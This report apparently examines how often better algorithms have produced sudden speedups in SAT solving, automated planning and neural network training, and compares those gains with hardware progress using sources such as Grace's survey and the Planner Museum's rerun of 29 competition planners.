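# How often better algorithms have produced sudden speedups in AI search, planning and training, and how those speedups compare with hardware progress

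## What is an algorithmic speedup, and how is it separated from faster hardware?

Programs that search for solutions, make plans or learn from data have become far faster since the 1990s. Part of the gain came from chips that carry out more operations per second, and part from methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. The gains from better methods are usually called algorithmic progress, which means better performance from the same amount of computing, whether through a new idea or more efficient code. The two sources are hard to tell apart in everyday use because people tend to run new programs on new machines.

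Search, in computer science, means looking for a good outcome among many possible sequences of choices. If a puzzle allows three moves at every position, a program has 3 positions to consider after one move, 9 after two, 59,049 after ten and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Computer scientists call this branching structure a search tree. It grows so quickly that a machine ten times faster gets only about two moves deeper in the same time. A rule for safely discarding one of the three moves at every position would shrink the twenty-move tree by a factor of more than 3,000, to about a million positions, but the ten-move tree by a factor of only 58. Faster hardware speeds up easy and hard problems by roughly the same factor, while a better method often saves more on harder problems. Chess and Go programs search trees of this kind. So do many solvers, which are programs that take any problem of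 a given type and search for a solution or a proof that none exists. SAT solvers decide whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. Solvers for linear programming (LP) optimise a linear quantity, such as a cost, under linear constraints, and solvers for mixed-integer programming (MIP) do the same with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

Automated planning is search over actions. In its simplest form, classical planning, the program knows the starting state, every action has a predictable effect, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A delivery problem with ten parcels and five depots has nearly ten million arrangements of the parcels (5 to the power of 10), before counting the trucks' positions. Planners handle this largely by using heuristics, which are estimates of the remaining distance to a solution, to choose where to search next.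 A planner with a perfect estimate would go straight to the goal, while one with a worthless estimate searches most of the space, so a better heuristic can cut the running time by orders of magnitude on the same machine.

Training sets the numerical parameters of a neural network by adjusting them step by step until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Researchers count the arithmetic operations this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total the training compute. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Algorithmic progress in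 training means reaching the same measured performance with less training compute.

### Speedups, time limits and jumps

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time for the same task on the same machine. Researchers test a solver on many specific problems, called instances, and stop each run at a time limit. Competitions often report coverage, the number of instances solved within fixed time and memory limits. Coverage is hard to convert into a speedup. A solver that becomes ten times faster only on instances it could already solve gains no coverage, while a solver that becomes 10% faster may gain several instances if they previously needed slightly more than the time limit.

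Running times on a typical benchmark range from fractions of a second to hours, and in an ordinary average the slowest instances swamp the rest. Many researchers therefore use the shifted geometric mean:

SGM = [(t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

Here t₁ to tₙ are the running times on n instances and s is a fixed shift, commonly one or ten seconds. Because the formula multiplies the times, halving the time on an easy instance counts as much as halving it on a hard one. The shift reduces this effect for trivial instances, where a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds would otherwise count as much as a fall from two hours to one.

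No average can correct for running times cut off by a time limit. Suppose an old solver takes 10 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, and is stopped at a limit of 10,000 seconds on a third that would have taken it 1,000,000. A new solver takes 5, 100 and 1,000 seconds. If the researcher records the limit as the old solver's time, the three speedups are 2, 10 and 10, with a geometric mean of 5.8. The true speedups are 2, 10 and 1,000, with a geometric mean of 27. Using a geometric mean shifted by ten seconds changes these results only slightly, to 5.3 and 25. Comparing total running times makes the gap much wider, with a recorded speedup of 10 and a true speedup of 906.

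In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) discuss a well-known comparison of mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers on 1,892 problems. Any run that failed to find the optimum within 30,000 seconds was counted as taking 30,000 seconds. Older, weaker solvers presumably hit this cap more often, so the recorded gain is too small. Hernandez and Brown think a cap is reasonable but expect the overall speedup to be sensitive to it. The cap is a bigger problem for identifying sudden speedups than for estimating an average rate, because an innovation that makes very hard instances easy produces its largest gains where the old solver has no recorded finishing time. Excluding the instances that the old solver failed to finish would discard those same gains.

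In this report, a jump is a single release, competition edition or innovation whose gain is at least three times the median gain in its series. This threshold is the report's own convention. Gain is measured as the logarithm of the speedup, so that successive gains add. For games, it is measured in Elo points, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. If a typical release makes a solver 1.5 times faster, a jump has to make it at least 1.5³, or about 3.4, times faster. If a typical release makes it only 1.1 times faster, 1.33 times is enough, so a jump need not be large in absolute terms. The result also depends on how often progress was measured, because a competition held every two years counts two years of work as one step.

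### How fast the machines improved

The most familiar measure of hardware progress is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years, an observation known as Moore's law. According to Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. But more transistors do not by themselves make a program run faster. Most older software follows a single thread of instructions, so how fast it runs depends on the speed of one processor core.

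The standard measure of that speed is SPECint, a suite of test programs (among them a compiler, a file compressor and a chess program) from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. A machine's score is the geometric mean of its speeds on the programs, each relative to a reference time. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) estimates from these scores that mainstream processors became 28 times faster between 1996 and 2004 (about 52% a year), but only 4.6 times faster in the next eight years (21% a year). Thompson (2020) reports a similar slowdown, with growth of 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, 23% to 2011, 12% to 2015 and 4% to 2018.

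Heat caused the break. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, a relation known as Dennard scaling, so makers could raise the clock rate with every generation. Thompson projects that a 2018 chip would have run at about 270 GHz if clock rates had kept climbing as they did between 1985 and 2002. The actual chip had six cores at 4 GHz. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) finds the same change in the SPEC records. Between the 2006 and 2017 versions of the suite, the average clock rate rose only from 2,519 to 2,571 MHz. The average number of cores doubled from 8.3 to 16.5, but extra cores barely speed up a solver that uses only one.

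Analysts disagree even about one benchmark in one decade. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a trend line to each version of SPECint and finds growth of about 26% a year for the 1990s versions, half of Thompson's rate, then 14% for the 2000s versions and 10.5% for the 2017 version. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of machines, because Shape of Code describes the average desktop computer, whereas *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* uses a line drawn by eye through the mainstream processors. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so analysts convert them using machines tested under both. This adds error, because in Wang and colleagues' tests a constant conversion factor accounted for only 70% to 83% of the variation in scores. Some compilers also spread supposedly single-threaded tests over several cores, and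 one test program, libquantum, had an outsized effect on the results.

Neural networks train on specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), whose progress is usually measured in performance per dollar. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that the performance bought by an average dollar of spending on AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers around 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

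These figures depend heavily on what goes into them. The 49% is based on peak specifications, with each operation weighted by the number of bits it handles. When Epoch AI measured raw GPU operations per second, it found growth of only about 20% a year, and treated the gains from tensor cores (circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks) and from less precise number formats separately. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower rate for price-performance than the current one. An older Epoch AI series included the cost of the server around each GPU, while the newer one includes only the price of the accelerator.

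Training compute can grow because developers spend more, as well as because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Developers made up most of the difference by paying for more chips and longer runs, and training costs rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

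To compare a speedup with any of these series, it helps to convert it into hardware-equivalent years, the years of hardware improvement that would give the same speedup:

hardware-equivalent years = log₂(speedup) × hardware doubling time

A tenfold speedup is 3.32 doublings. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, the pace commonly quoted for the 1980s and 1990s, a tenfold speedup equals 5.0 years of hardware progress. If single-core speed grows 20% a year, a round figure for the years after 2004, speed doubles every 3.8 years, and the same speedup equals 12.6 years of progress.

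| Hardware series | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Value of a tenfold speedup (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month doubling | Rule of thumb | 59% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Single core, 1996–2004 | *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* | 52% | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| AI chips per dollar, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2021 | Our World in Data | 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
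| Average desktop, 1995 version of SPECint | Shape of Code | 26% | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Single core after 2004 | Rounded rate | 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| Average desktop, 2017 version of SPECint | Shape of Code | 10.5% | 6.9 | 23.1 |
| Single core, 2015–2018 | Thompson | 4% | 17.7 | 58.7 |

The same improvement in a program can thus equal five years of hardware progress or nearly sixty. If a field's methods improved at a constant rate, they would seem to pull further ahead of hardware every year after 2004, merely because processors were improving more slowly. Prices make a similar difference. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 50 in a decade at 48% a year, but by a factor of 2 at 8%. The fairest comparison uses the machines that people in the field had at the time. Even then, an annual rate of hardware progress leaves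 out the gains from switching to a different type of chip. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that moving one image-recognition network from an ordinary processor to a GPU made it at least 35 times faster, a gain that would not appear in data for either type of chip alone.

### Six ways of separating methods from machines

Researchers have tried six designs for isolating the algorithmic part, which differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

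The most direct method is to run successive releases of a solver on the same computer, with the same problem instances and time limit, so that only the program changes. Hernandez and Brown note that this works well for commercial LP and MIP solvers, because their makers sold distinct releases over two decades. The method measures each release's speedup separately, so it gives unusually good evidence about sudden speedups. Its weakness is that a modern test can put old releases at a disadvantage they did not have in use, because programmers wrote them for small memories and for the problems customers had at the time.

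Running an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine gives four running times, rather than the two from a single machine. Each comparison can then hold either the program or the machine fixed, with the same problem instances throughout. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this for SAT in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), comparing new solvers on old hardware with solvers about twenty years older on new hardware. This method can also reveal gains that depend on the program and machine together. Suppose an old program takes 1,000 seconds on an old machine and 100 on a new one, while a new program takes 100 and 5. The new program is 10 times faster than the old one on the old machine but 20 times faster on the new machine, perhaps because its author arranged the data to suit modern memory. Changing only the program or only the machine gives a tenfold speedup, but changing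 both gives a speedup of 200 rather than 100, and there is no uniquely correct way to assign the extra factor of two. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider accept that the two kinds of progress cannot be separated entirely, since programmers exploit new hardware features and chip designers respond to the demands of modern algorithms.

When old programs no longer run, or nobody kept them, researchers can start from a trend in performance and subtract the part that faster hardware should explain. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the first broad survey of the subject, used this method for games. The task and the performance scale stay fixed, while programs and machines change together, so the result depends on the estimate of hardware's contribution. Suppose the best program in some game gained 600 Elo points in a decade in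 which machines doubled in speed five times. Better methods would account for 350 of those points if each doubling added 50, but only 200 if each added 80.

Isolating algorithmic progress from a fall in prices means subtracting economic factors as well as hardware gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance from frontier language models fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, and attributes the fall to economic forces, hardware and algorithms. In an example from Hernandez and Brown, the number of operations needed to reach a fixed training target in image recognition fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest with the same target cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, partly through faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

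Statistical fits to many models do without old machines and old programs altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the approach for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), and Ho and colleagues adapted it to language. They begin from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

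E is the loss that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model performs as though it had more parameters and training text than it really did. If this effective size doubles every T_N years and the effective data every T_D years, effective compute doubles every 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D) years. The fit covers 231 models from the published record and controls statistically for model size and data.

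This approach is poorly suited to detecting sudden jumps because its formula assumes that progress follows a constant exponential trend, which would smooth out any abrupt step. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time, and these predicted held-out models about as well as their preferred version. The smoothness of the fitted curve is therefore an assumption that the data do little to confirm.

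Ablation, which means removing one innovation at a time, comes closest to a controlled experiment. Researchers train a network with and without a single component, keeping the data, the hardware and the rest of the design the same. The result is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the innovation cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. Sometimes a calculation can replace the experiment. Ho and colleagues calculate that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which implies a better balance between model size and training text, cuts training compute by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the frontier models of their day, depending on model size. In 2022 Karpathy worked in the opposite direction, adding a modern loss function, optimiser and regularisation (measures against overfitting) to a digit-recognition network from 1989. These changes cut its error rate by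 60% without making it larger. Gains measured in either direction can't simply be multiplied. Two components that each save a factor of 2 may save a factor of 3 together if they fix the same weakness, or 5 if each makes the other more useful.

Algorithms can be compared by their theoretical running time, which is the number of steps they take as a function of the input size n. This keeps the mathematical problem fixed and excludes the effects of machines and code. A simple method of sorting a list needs on the order of n² steps, while quicksort needs about n log n on average. The difference is a factor of roughly 100 for a thousand items and roughly 50,000 for a million. In 2021 Sherry and Thompson traced such improvements for 113 problems. As *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises their findings, 14% of the problems had improved dramatically and 30% to 43%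 had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, but around half had barely improved. According to Ho and colleagues, the comparison with Moore's law holds for inputs of about a million items and would come out differently at other sizes. Many of the problems without progress had little left to gain, since Liu and colleagues later found that about half of those in their dataset already have algorithms whose growth with n is the best possible.

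Theoretical analysis is less useful for the programs that matter most here. The best SAT solvers and planners still take exponential time in the worst case, so the formulas barely reflect their large practical gains. Hernandez and Brown consider such analysis impractical for neural networks, because the solutions are approximate and there is no clear measure of a problem's difficulty.

### Grace's survey and the question of smoothness

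Grace studied the history of algorithms because it may suggest what to expect if machine intelligence ever improves as quickly as its underlying algorithms can be improved. She asked how fast progress is, whether it is "smooth or lumpy", and how much of it comes at once from large insights and how much from later tinkering. The size of jumps mattered to her because it affects how abrupt a transition to advanced AI might be. It also affects competition. If a single insight can bring a large gain immediately, a small group that gets lucky may pull far ahead and stay there, whereas gains from years of refinement give rivals time to catch up. She did not treat past rates as a forecast, since the researchers, investment and technology would all be different during such a transition.

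The survey covers SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (including linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. Its main finding was that gains from algorithmic progress were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. These percentages make most sense as shares of the number of doublings. Hardware that doubles in performance every 18 months goes through ten doublings in fifteen years, an improvement of about 1,000 times. Algorithmic gains half as large would be five doublings, or a factor of 32, and equally large gains would be another factor of 1,000. The survey also concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

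Both statements depend on the units. Grace gives the example of a chess program that becomes twice as fast. The number of positions it examines, the depth of its search and its Elo rating follow different growth curves, so progress can slow down on one measure while speeding up on another. Accuracy scores can also mislead. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise from 89% to 94% with a rise from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five percentage points, but the first cuts errors by less than half and the second cuts them by a factor of about 500.

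Grace called her report a collection of first glances and advised readers to treat many of its estimates as optimistic, because people tend to notice and report the problems on which progress is fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50% to 100% range "with low confidence" and does not update it for developments after 2013. The finding that progress was smooth needs even more caution, because a yearly curve cannot distinguish twelve months of small improvements from one release that produced most of the year's gain. Averaging across problems can also hide sudden gains. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the smooth progress in MIP to a measure that combines many problems of different difficulty, and Grace found that modest overall gains in the SAT competitions were made up of widely varying improvements on particular problems.

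## How often has automated planning jumped forward?

Classical planning has one very large jump on record. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) found that Fast Forward (FF), a planner released in 2000, solves about thirteen times as many problems in a modern benchmark as the best surviving planner from 1998. No later record-holder beat its predecessor by more than 21%. The study reran old entrants to the International Planning Competition (IPC), held every few years since 1998. Entrants receive problems written in a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The problems are grouped into domains, such as parcel delivery or elevator control, and those in the same domain share a set of actions.

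### From the planning graph to the relaxed plan

A small delivery problem can show what changed between 1998 and 2000. Three depots, A, B and C, lie in a row, and a truck starts at A. Parcel 1 must go from A to C, and parcel 2 from C to A. The possible actions are driving to a neighbouring depot, loading a parcel and unloading one. The truck has 3 possible positions and each parcel has 4 (the three depots or the truck), which gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. The shortest plan has eight actions: load parcel 1, drive to B, drive to C, unload parcel 1, load parcel 2, drive to B, drive to A, unload parcel 2.

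Graphplan, which Blum and Furst published in the 1990s, first builds a planning graph of alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer holds the facts true at the start, the next holds every action they allow, and the one after that holds every fact that could then be true. Graphplan also marks pairs of facts or actions that conflict, such as the truck being at A and at B at once. When all the goals appear in one layer with no conflict marked between them, it searches backwards through the graph for a plan, and if it finds none, it adds another layer. Actions that do not interfere can share a step, so the truck can unload parcel 1 and load parcel 2 in a single step at C. This way, the shortest plan has seven steps. If Graphplan ignored the conflicts, both goals would appear after four.

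Planning as satisfiability turns the question "is there a plan with seven steps?" into a formula of true/false variables. The delivery problem has 11 possible facts and 16 possible actions. With one variable for each fact at each of eight moments, and one for each action at each of seven steps, the formula has 200 variables. Its clauses encode the starting facts, the goals, and what each action requires and changes. The planner tries successive numbers of steps until a SAT solver finds values that make the formula true, then reads the plan from those values. BlackBox, which competed in 1998, built its formula from a planning graph. Planners of this kind benefit from every improvement in SAT solvers, but in their basic form they have to rule out every shorter plan first, as Graphplan does, which is wasted work if the user would accept any plan.

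The Heuristic Search Planner (HSP), another entrant in the 1998 planning competition, searched forward from the initial state, guided by a heuristic that ignored which facts an action makes false. Under this heuristic, a truck that drives from A to B is at B but also still at A. HSP estimated the number of actions needed for each goal separately, then added the estimates. Suppose a truck at A must take parcel 1 through B to C and bring parcel 2 back from C to A. HSP counts four actions for parcel 1 (load, drive, drive, unload). It also counts four for parcel 2 (drive, drive, load, unload), because the truck still counts as being at A and can unload there without driving back. The total of eight is correct only because HSP counts the drive to C twice and leaves out the drive back, and these two errors cancel out. Each further parcel from A to C would add two actions to the real plan but four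 to HSP's estimate.

FF removed the double counting by finding an actual plan for the relaxed problem and using its length as the estimate. From the start, the relaxed plan is to load parcel 1, drive to B, drive to C, unload parcel 1, load parcel 2 and unload it at A, which is six actions. Loading parcel 1 lowers the estimate to five, while driving away empty leaves it at six because the truck would have to come back, so FF loads the parcel. Driving to B and then to C leaves the estimate at five, because each drive removes one action from the relaxed plan but adds a drive back to deliver parcel 2. On a plateau like this, FF searches outward in all directions until it finds a state with a lower estimate, which it reaches here by unloading parcel 1 or loading parcel 2 at C. After that, the estimate falls by one with every action until it reaches zero. FF also saves effort by looking first at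 the actions that the relaxed plan suggests for the current state. Finding a relaxed plan is fast because nothing achieved is undone, so the planner never has to backtrack.

Later planners mostly added information to this scheme. LAMA, first released in 2008, counts landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. For example, each parcel must be in the truck at some point, and the truck must visit C. LAMA alternates between two queues of states, one ordered by the number of outstanding landmarks and the other by FF's heuristic, so the search can continue when one of them reaches a plateau. Mercury (2014) ignores harmful effects for only some of the variables that describe a state. In the delivery problem, it could track the truck's true position and relax only the parcels, so its estimate would include the drive back.

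Width-based search selects states by their novelty as well as their apparent closeness to the goal. The simplest form keeps a state only if it contains a fact that has not yet appeared in the search. In the delivery problem, at most 11 of the 48 states could pass this test, and the reduction grows rapidly with the number of parcels. Looser versions also keep a state if it contains a new pair of facts, and best-first versions combine novelty with a count of unmet goals.

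Portfolios run several planners in turn on the same instance. This is a good use of time because planners that succeed usually do so well within their time limit. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) ran 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems with a limit of 30 minutes. For each version, the median time of a successful run was between 0.1 and 4.3 seconds. A planner that has found nothing after five minutes will probably find nothing in thirty, so the remaining time is better spent on a different planner.

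### Twenty-nine planners on one cluster

Lequen and colleagues collected 29 planners that had done well in competitions from 1998 to 2023, and repaired them where necessary to run on a current operating system. They usually took the top three from each competition, or the top three from each relevant track when there were two. They tested all 29 on 42 domains introduced by the competitions between 1998 and 2018. The original instances are often too easy for modern planners, so they used rescaled ones. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory on the same type of processor, and they scored the planners by coverage.

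| Year | Record-holder | Instances solved | Ratio to previous record | Instances added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox2 | 42 | – | – |
| 2000 | FF | 537 | 12.8 | 248 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 | 1.20 | 13 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 | 1.21 | 46 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 | 1.05 | 13 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 | 1.13 | 27 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 | 1.03 | 5 |

On a logarithmic scale, FF accounts for 82% of the rise from 42 to 953. Of the six steps that set a new record, only FF's was at least three times the median. If the competitions of 2002, 2004 and 2006, which set no new record, also count as steps, the median gain falls to 5% and both versions of LAMA pass the threshold too. The nine intervals therefore contain either one jump or three, depending on whether those three competitions are counted.

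Other planners besides FF also improved sharply in 2000. HSP2, the successor to HSP, solved 299 instances, against 37 for the original. System R, a planner written in the Prolog language that works backwards from one goal at a time, solved 269. Even without FF, the record would have risen sevenfold. The jump came during a short period when several groups made forward and backward search work, and FF was the most successful of their planners.

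Many of the later records came from combining existing methods. LAMA uses FF's heuristic alongside landmarks, and Saarplan is a portfolio of planners. Levitron combines Maidu, a width-based planner (895 instances), with Powerlifted, which works with general action descriptions without first listing every concrete action. Lequen and colleagues also measured how much the planners' sets of solved instances overlap, and noted that planners with little overlap are promising partners in a portfolio.

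### Has progress been steady since 2008?

Lequen and colleagues conclude that progress has been steady, which is true in the sense that every competition since 2008 produced a planner that beat the previous best. But the pace ranged from 46 additional instances solved per year between 2008 and 2011 to 5 per year between 2018 and 2023. Part of the slowdown could be because fewer instances were left to solve. If every domain has 30 instances, as the warehouse-scanning domain Scanalyzer does, the full set has 1,260, and Levitron solved 76% of them. The last interval was still slow relative to the number of unsolved instances, which Levitron cut by 8%, compared with 24% for Saarplan.

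FF's advance also looks less exceptional by this measure. It cut the unsolved instances by 41%, from 1,218 to 723, which is the largest cut in the series but less than three times the median in logarithms. FF solved 12.8 times as many instances as BlackBox2 in large part because BlackBox2 solved only 42, 23 of them in domains from 2008. The benchmark's designers had chosen sizes that would challenge planners built two decades later. The instances that people used at the time would have given a very different ratio. According to Howe and Dahlman, the entrants in the first round of the 1998 competition together solved all but 52 of the 140 problems, so a perfect planner would have solved only 1.6 times as many.

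Some of the 1998 planners also had a harder task. BlackBox2 and IPP, a descendant of Graphplan that solved 40 instances, look for plans with the fewest steps, which coverage doesn't take into account. FF doesn't have this requirement, and that must explain some of its lead. It can't explain all of it, because HSP didn't have the requirement either and solved only 37 instances.

People at the competitions could not see how large the step was. The judges in 2000 found it "impossible to say that any one planner was the best" and placed FF in the top group together with TalPlanner, which used knowledge tailored by hand to each domain. The Museum's figures for the 2000 domains help explain their caution, since FF solved 62 instances, System R 61 and HSP2 57. FF's large lead came from how well its method carried over to other domains, many of which did not exist yet. In the 2008 domains, for example,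 it solved 119 instances, against 90 for HSP2 and 42 for System R.

Howe and Dahlman wrote in 2002 that planners were solving much harder problems than in the past. But when they compared successive versions of four planners, only one solved more problems in its latest version than in its first, rising from 240 to 421 over four versions. The latest versions of the other three solved 1% to 12% fewer problems than the first, although later versions tended to be faster on the problems that both could solve. A field can evidently progress quickly even when most new versions of its programs don't solve more problems than earlier ones.

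Some domains saw progress during the overall standstill between 2000 and 2008. On the domains introduced in 2004, Fast Diagonally Downward, an entrant of that year, solved 77 instances, while FF solved 37. It solved 458 instances overall, fewer than FF, because it did worse on other domains. Lequen and colleagues also excluded the SGPlan family, which won prizes in the mid-2000s, after finding that its 2008 entry relied on knowledge of particular domains. They could not obtain the source code of some other planners from before 2008. The best planners of those years may therefore have performed better than these results show.

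Some old planners are still the best at particular tasks. System R solves all 30 Scanalyzer instances, while almost every other planner, including most of those from 2023, solves no more than 20. In Satellite, a domain from 2002, SimPlanner, from the same year, solves about twice as many instances as recent planners. Among all 29 planners, System R comes first or ties for first in eight of the 42 domains, and FF in five. Saarplan does so in 17 domains and Levitron in 14, although Levitron has the higher overall total.

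Recent progress looks weakest when measured by speed. The 2023 competition's Agile Track scored how quickly a planner finds any plan. LAMA, whose first version dates from 2008, outperformed every entrant in that track, even though the coverage record had risen by 22% since LAMA's 2011 version. It also came fourth of 22 in the track for plan quality. DecStar, the official winner of the Agile Track, had dropped landmarks to save computing time, and it solves only 20 more of the Museum's instances than LAMA does (801 against 781).

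The size of a step also depends heavily on who chooses the instances. *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition*, by Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya, reports that the new LAMA solved 250 of 280 instances in the 2011 competition and the 2008 version solved 188, a ratio of 1.33, compared with 1.21 in the Museum. The organisers of the next competition, Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey (2018), describe in *What You Always Wanted to Know about the Deterministic Part of IPC* how they ran the 2011 version of LAMA on their own machines and instances. It solved 134 of 280, and Mercury solved 172. Mercury's lead was 28% in that competition and 5% in the Museum. The 2014 winner, a portfolio called IBaCoP2, solved 198, or 48% more than LAMA. Its absence from the Museum's 29 planners may make the step from 2011 to 2014 look smaller than it was.

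The ranking of older planners can even reverse between tests. Vallati and colleagues also tested FF and LPG, a local-search planner from 2002, with a limit of five minutes. LPG solved 54 instances and FF 28, whereas in the Museum FF solves nearly three times as many as LPG. Vallati and colleagues warned that such comparisons favour recent planners, because developers tune their programs on past competition problems and because the 2014 planners were used to help determine which instances were suitably hard. Howe and Dahlman had found the same bias at the level of domains, with eight of the nine planner versions they checked doing significantly better on the problems their developers had used. The organisers of the IPC's 2026 numeric track acknowledge in their call for domains that teams will have an advantage if their own domain is selected, and treat this as an incentive to submit good domains.

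### How much would faster machines have added?

Nobody seems to have run old and new planners on both old and new hardware, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did for SAT solvers. The Museum used one type of processor, and so did Vallati and colleagues. Howe and Dahlman came closest by running their 13 planner versions on two Sun workstations, one with more than twice the processor speed and twice the memory of the other. The number of problems solved differed by at most 7% according to their table, and by at most 5% according to the raw counts behind it. Together, the 13 versions solved 2,632 problems on the slower machine and 2,686 on the faster one, a gain of 2%. However, the two machines were close in age, so the experiment could not show whether newer planners make better use of much newer hardware.

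Curves of coverage against time provide another estimate, since doubling the time limit has roughly the same effect as doubling the speed of the processor (though not of the memory). For the 2011 competition's multi-core track, Linares López and colleagues report how many instances three planners had solved after 13 seconds and after the full 30 minutes, which is 138 times longer, or about seven doublings.

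| Planner | Solved after 13 seconds | Solved after 30 minutes | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHSFF | 120 | 163 | 4% |
| YAHSP2-MT | 109 | 153 | 5% |
| ArvandHerd | 119 | 236 | 10% |

At these rates, doubling a machine's speed increases the number of instances solved by 4% to 10%. Single-core speed grew by a factor of about 2.3 in the two years between BlackBox2 and FF, so better hardware might have raised coverage by about 5% to 12%. Coverage actually rose by more than 1,100%. Even at 10% per doubling, matching that rise would take 26 doublings, or a machine about 67 million times faster. That figure should not be taken literally, because the rates come from planners that already solved a large share of their instances, and coverage may respond differently when it starts near zero. But no plausible correction would let two years of hardware progress explain FF's gain.

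The later gains from better methods are of the same order of magnitude as those from hardware. At Thompson's growth rates for single cores, a 2018 processor was about 33 times as fast as one from 2000. Slowing the Museum's machines by that factor would reduce the number of instances FF solves from 537 to between 330 and 430, ignoring the effect of smaller memories. Faster machines would therefore have improved FF's result by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 over those 18 years, while better methods raised the record on the same machine from 537 to 926, a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, methods contributed between 1.1 and 2.5 times as much as hardware. The range is wide because the estimate for FF relies on time curves from three other planners, run on other instances.

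Planners have made little use of the extra processor cores that replaced rising clock speeds after 2005. In 2011, the best multi-core planner solved 14 fewer instances than LAMA solved on the same problems in the ordinary track, despite having more processing power. In 2014, Vallati and colleagues compared IBaCoP2 running on one core with the winner of their multi-core track running on four. With the same 30-minute limit, IBaCoP2 solved 179 instances and the multi-core winner solved 161. Parallel planners have to share memory among their processes, and the multi-core version of IBaCoP ran short of memory.

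### Planning for the cheapest plan

Optimal planners must return a plan with the lowest possible cost, so they have to rule out every cheaper one. Most use a form of A*, a search method that guarantees the best solution as long as its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. FF's heuristic can overestimate it, because the relaxed plan it finds may be longer than necessary. The Museum does not cover optimal planners, so the evidence comes from two competitions.

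Abstraction heuristics merge many states into one and solve the smaller problem exactly. If the abstraction in the delivery example follows the truck and parcel 1 but ignores parcel 2, it has 12 states and its shortest solution takes four actions, so the full problem needs at least four. Planning researchers borrowed one form of abstraction, the pattern database, from research on sliding-tile puzzles. Merge-and-shrink is more flexible. It combines the variables one at a time and groups states together whenever the table of states grows too large.

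LM-cut builds its estimate from sets of actions, called cuts, chosen so that every plan must use at least one action from each set. It finds a cut in the relaxed problem, adds the cost of the cheapest action in it to the estimate, subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the cut, and repeats until the relaxed goal can be reached at zero cost. The subtraction prevents it from counting the same cost twice. Cost partitioning applies this principle to any collection of heuristics. A drive that costs 1 might count as 0.5 in an abstraction that tracks parcel 1 and 0.5 in another that tracks parcel 2. The planner can then add the two estimates without exceeding the true cost.

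Symbolic search uses little or no heuristic guidance. It stores sets of states as compact decision diagrams and expands each set in one operation. It often searches forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time.

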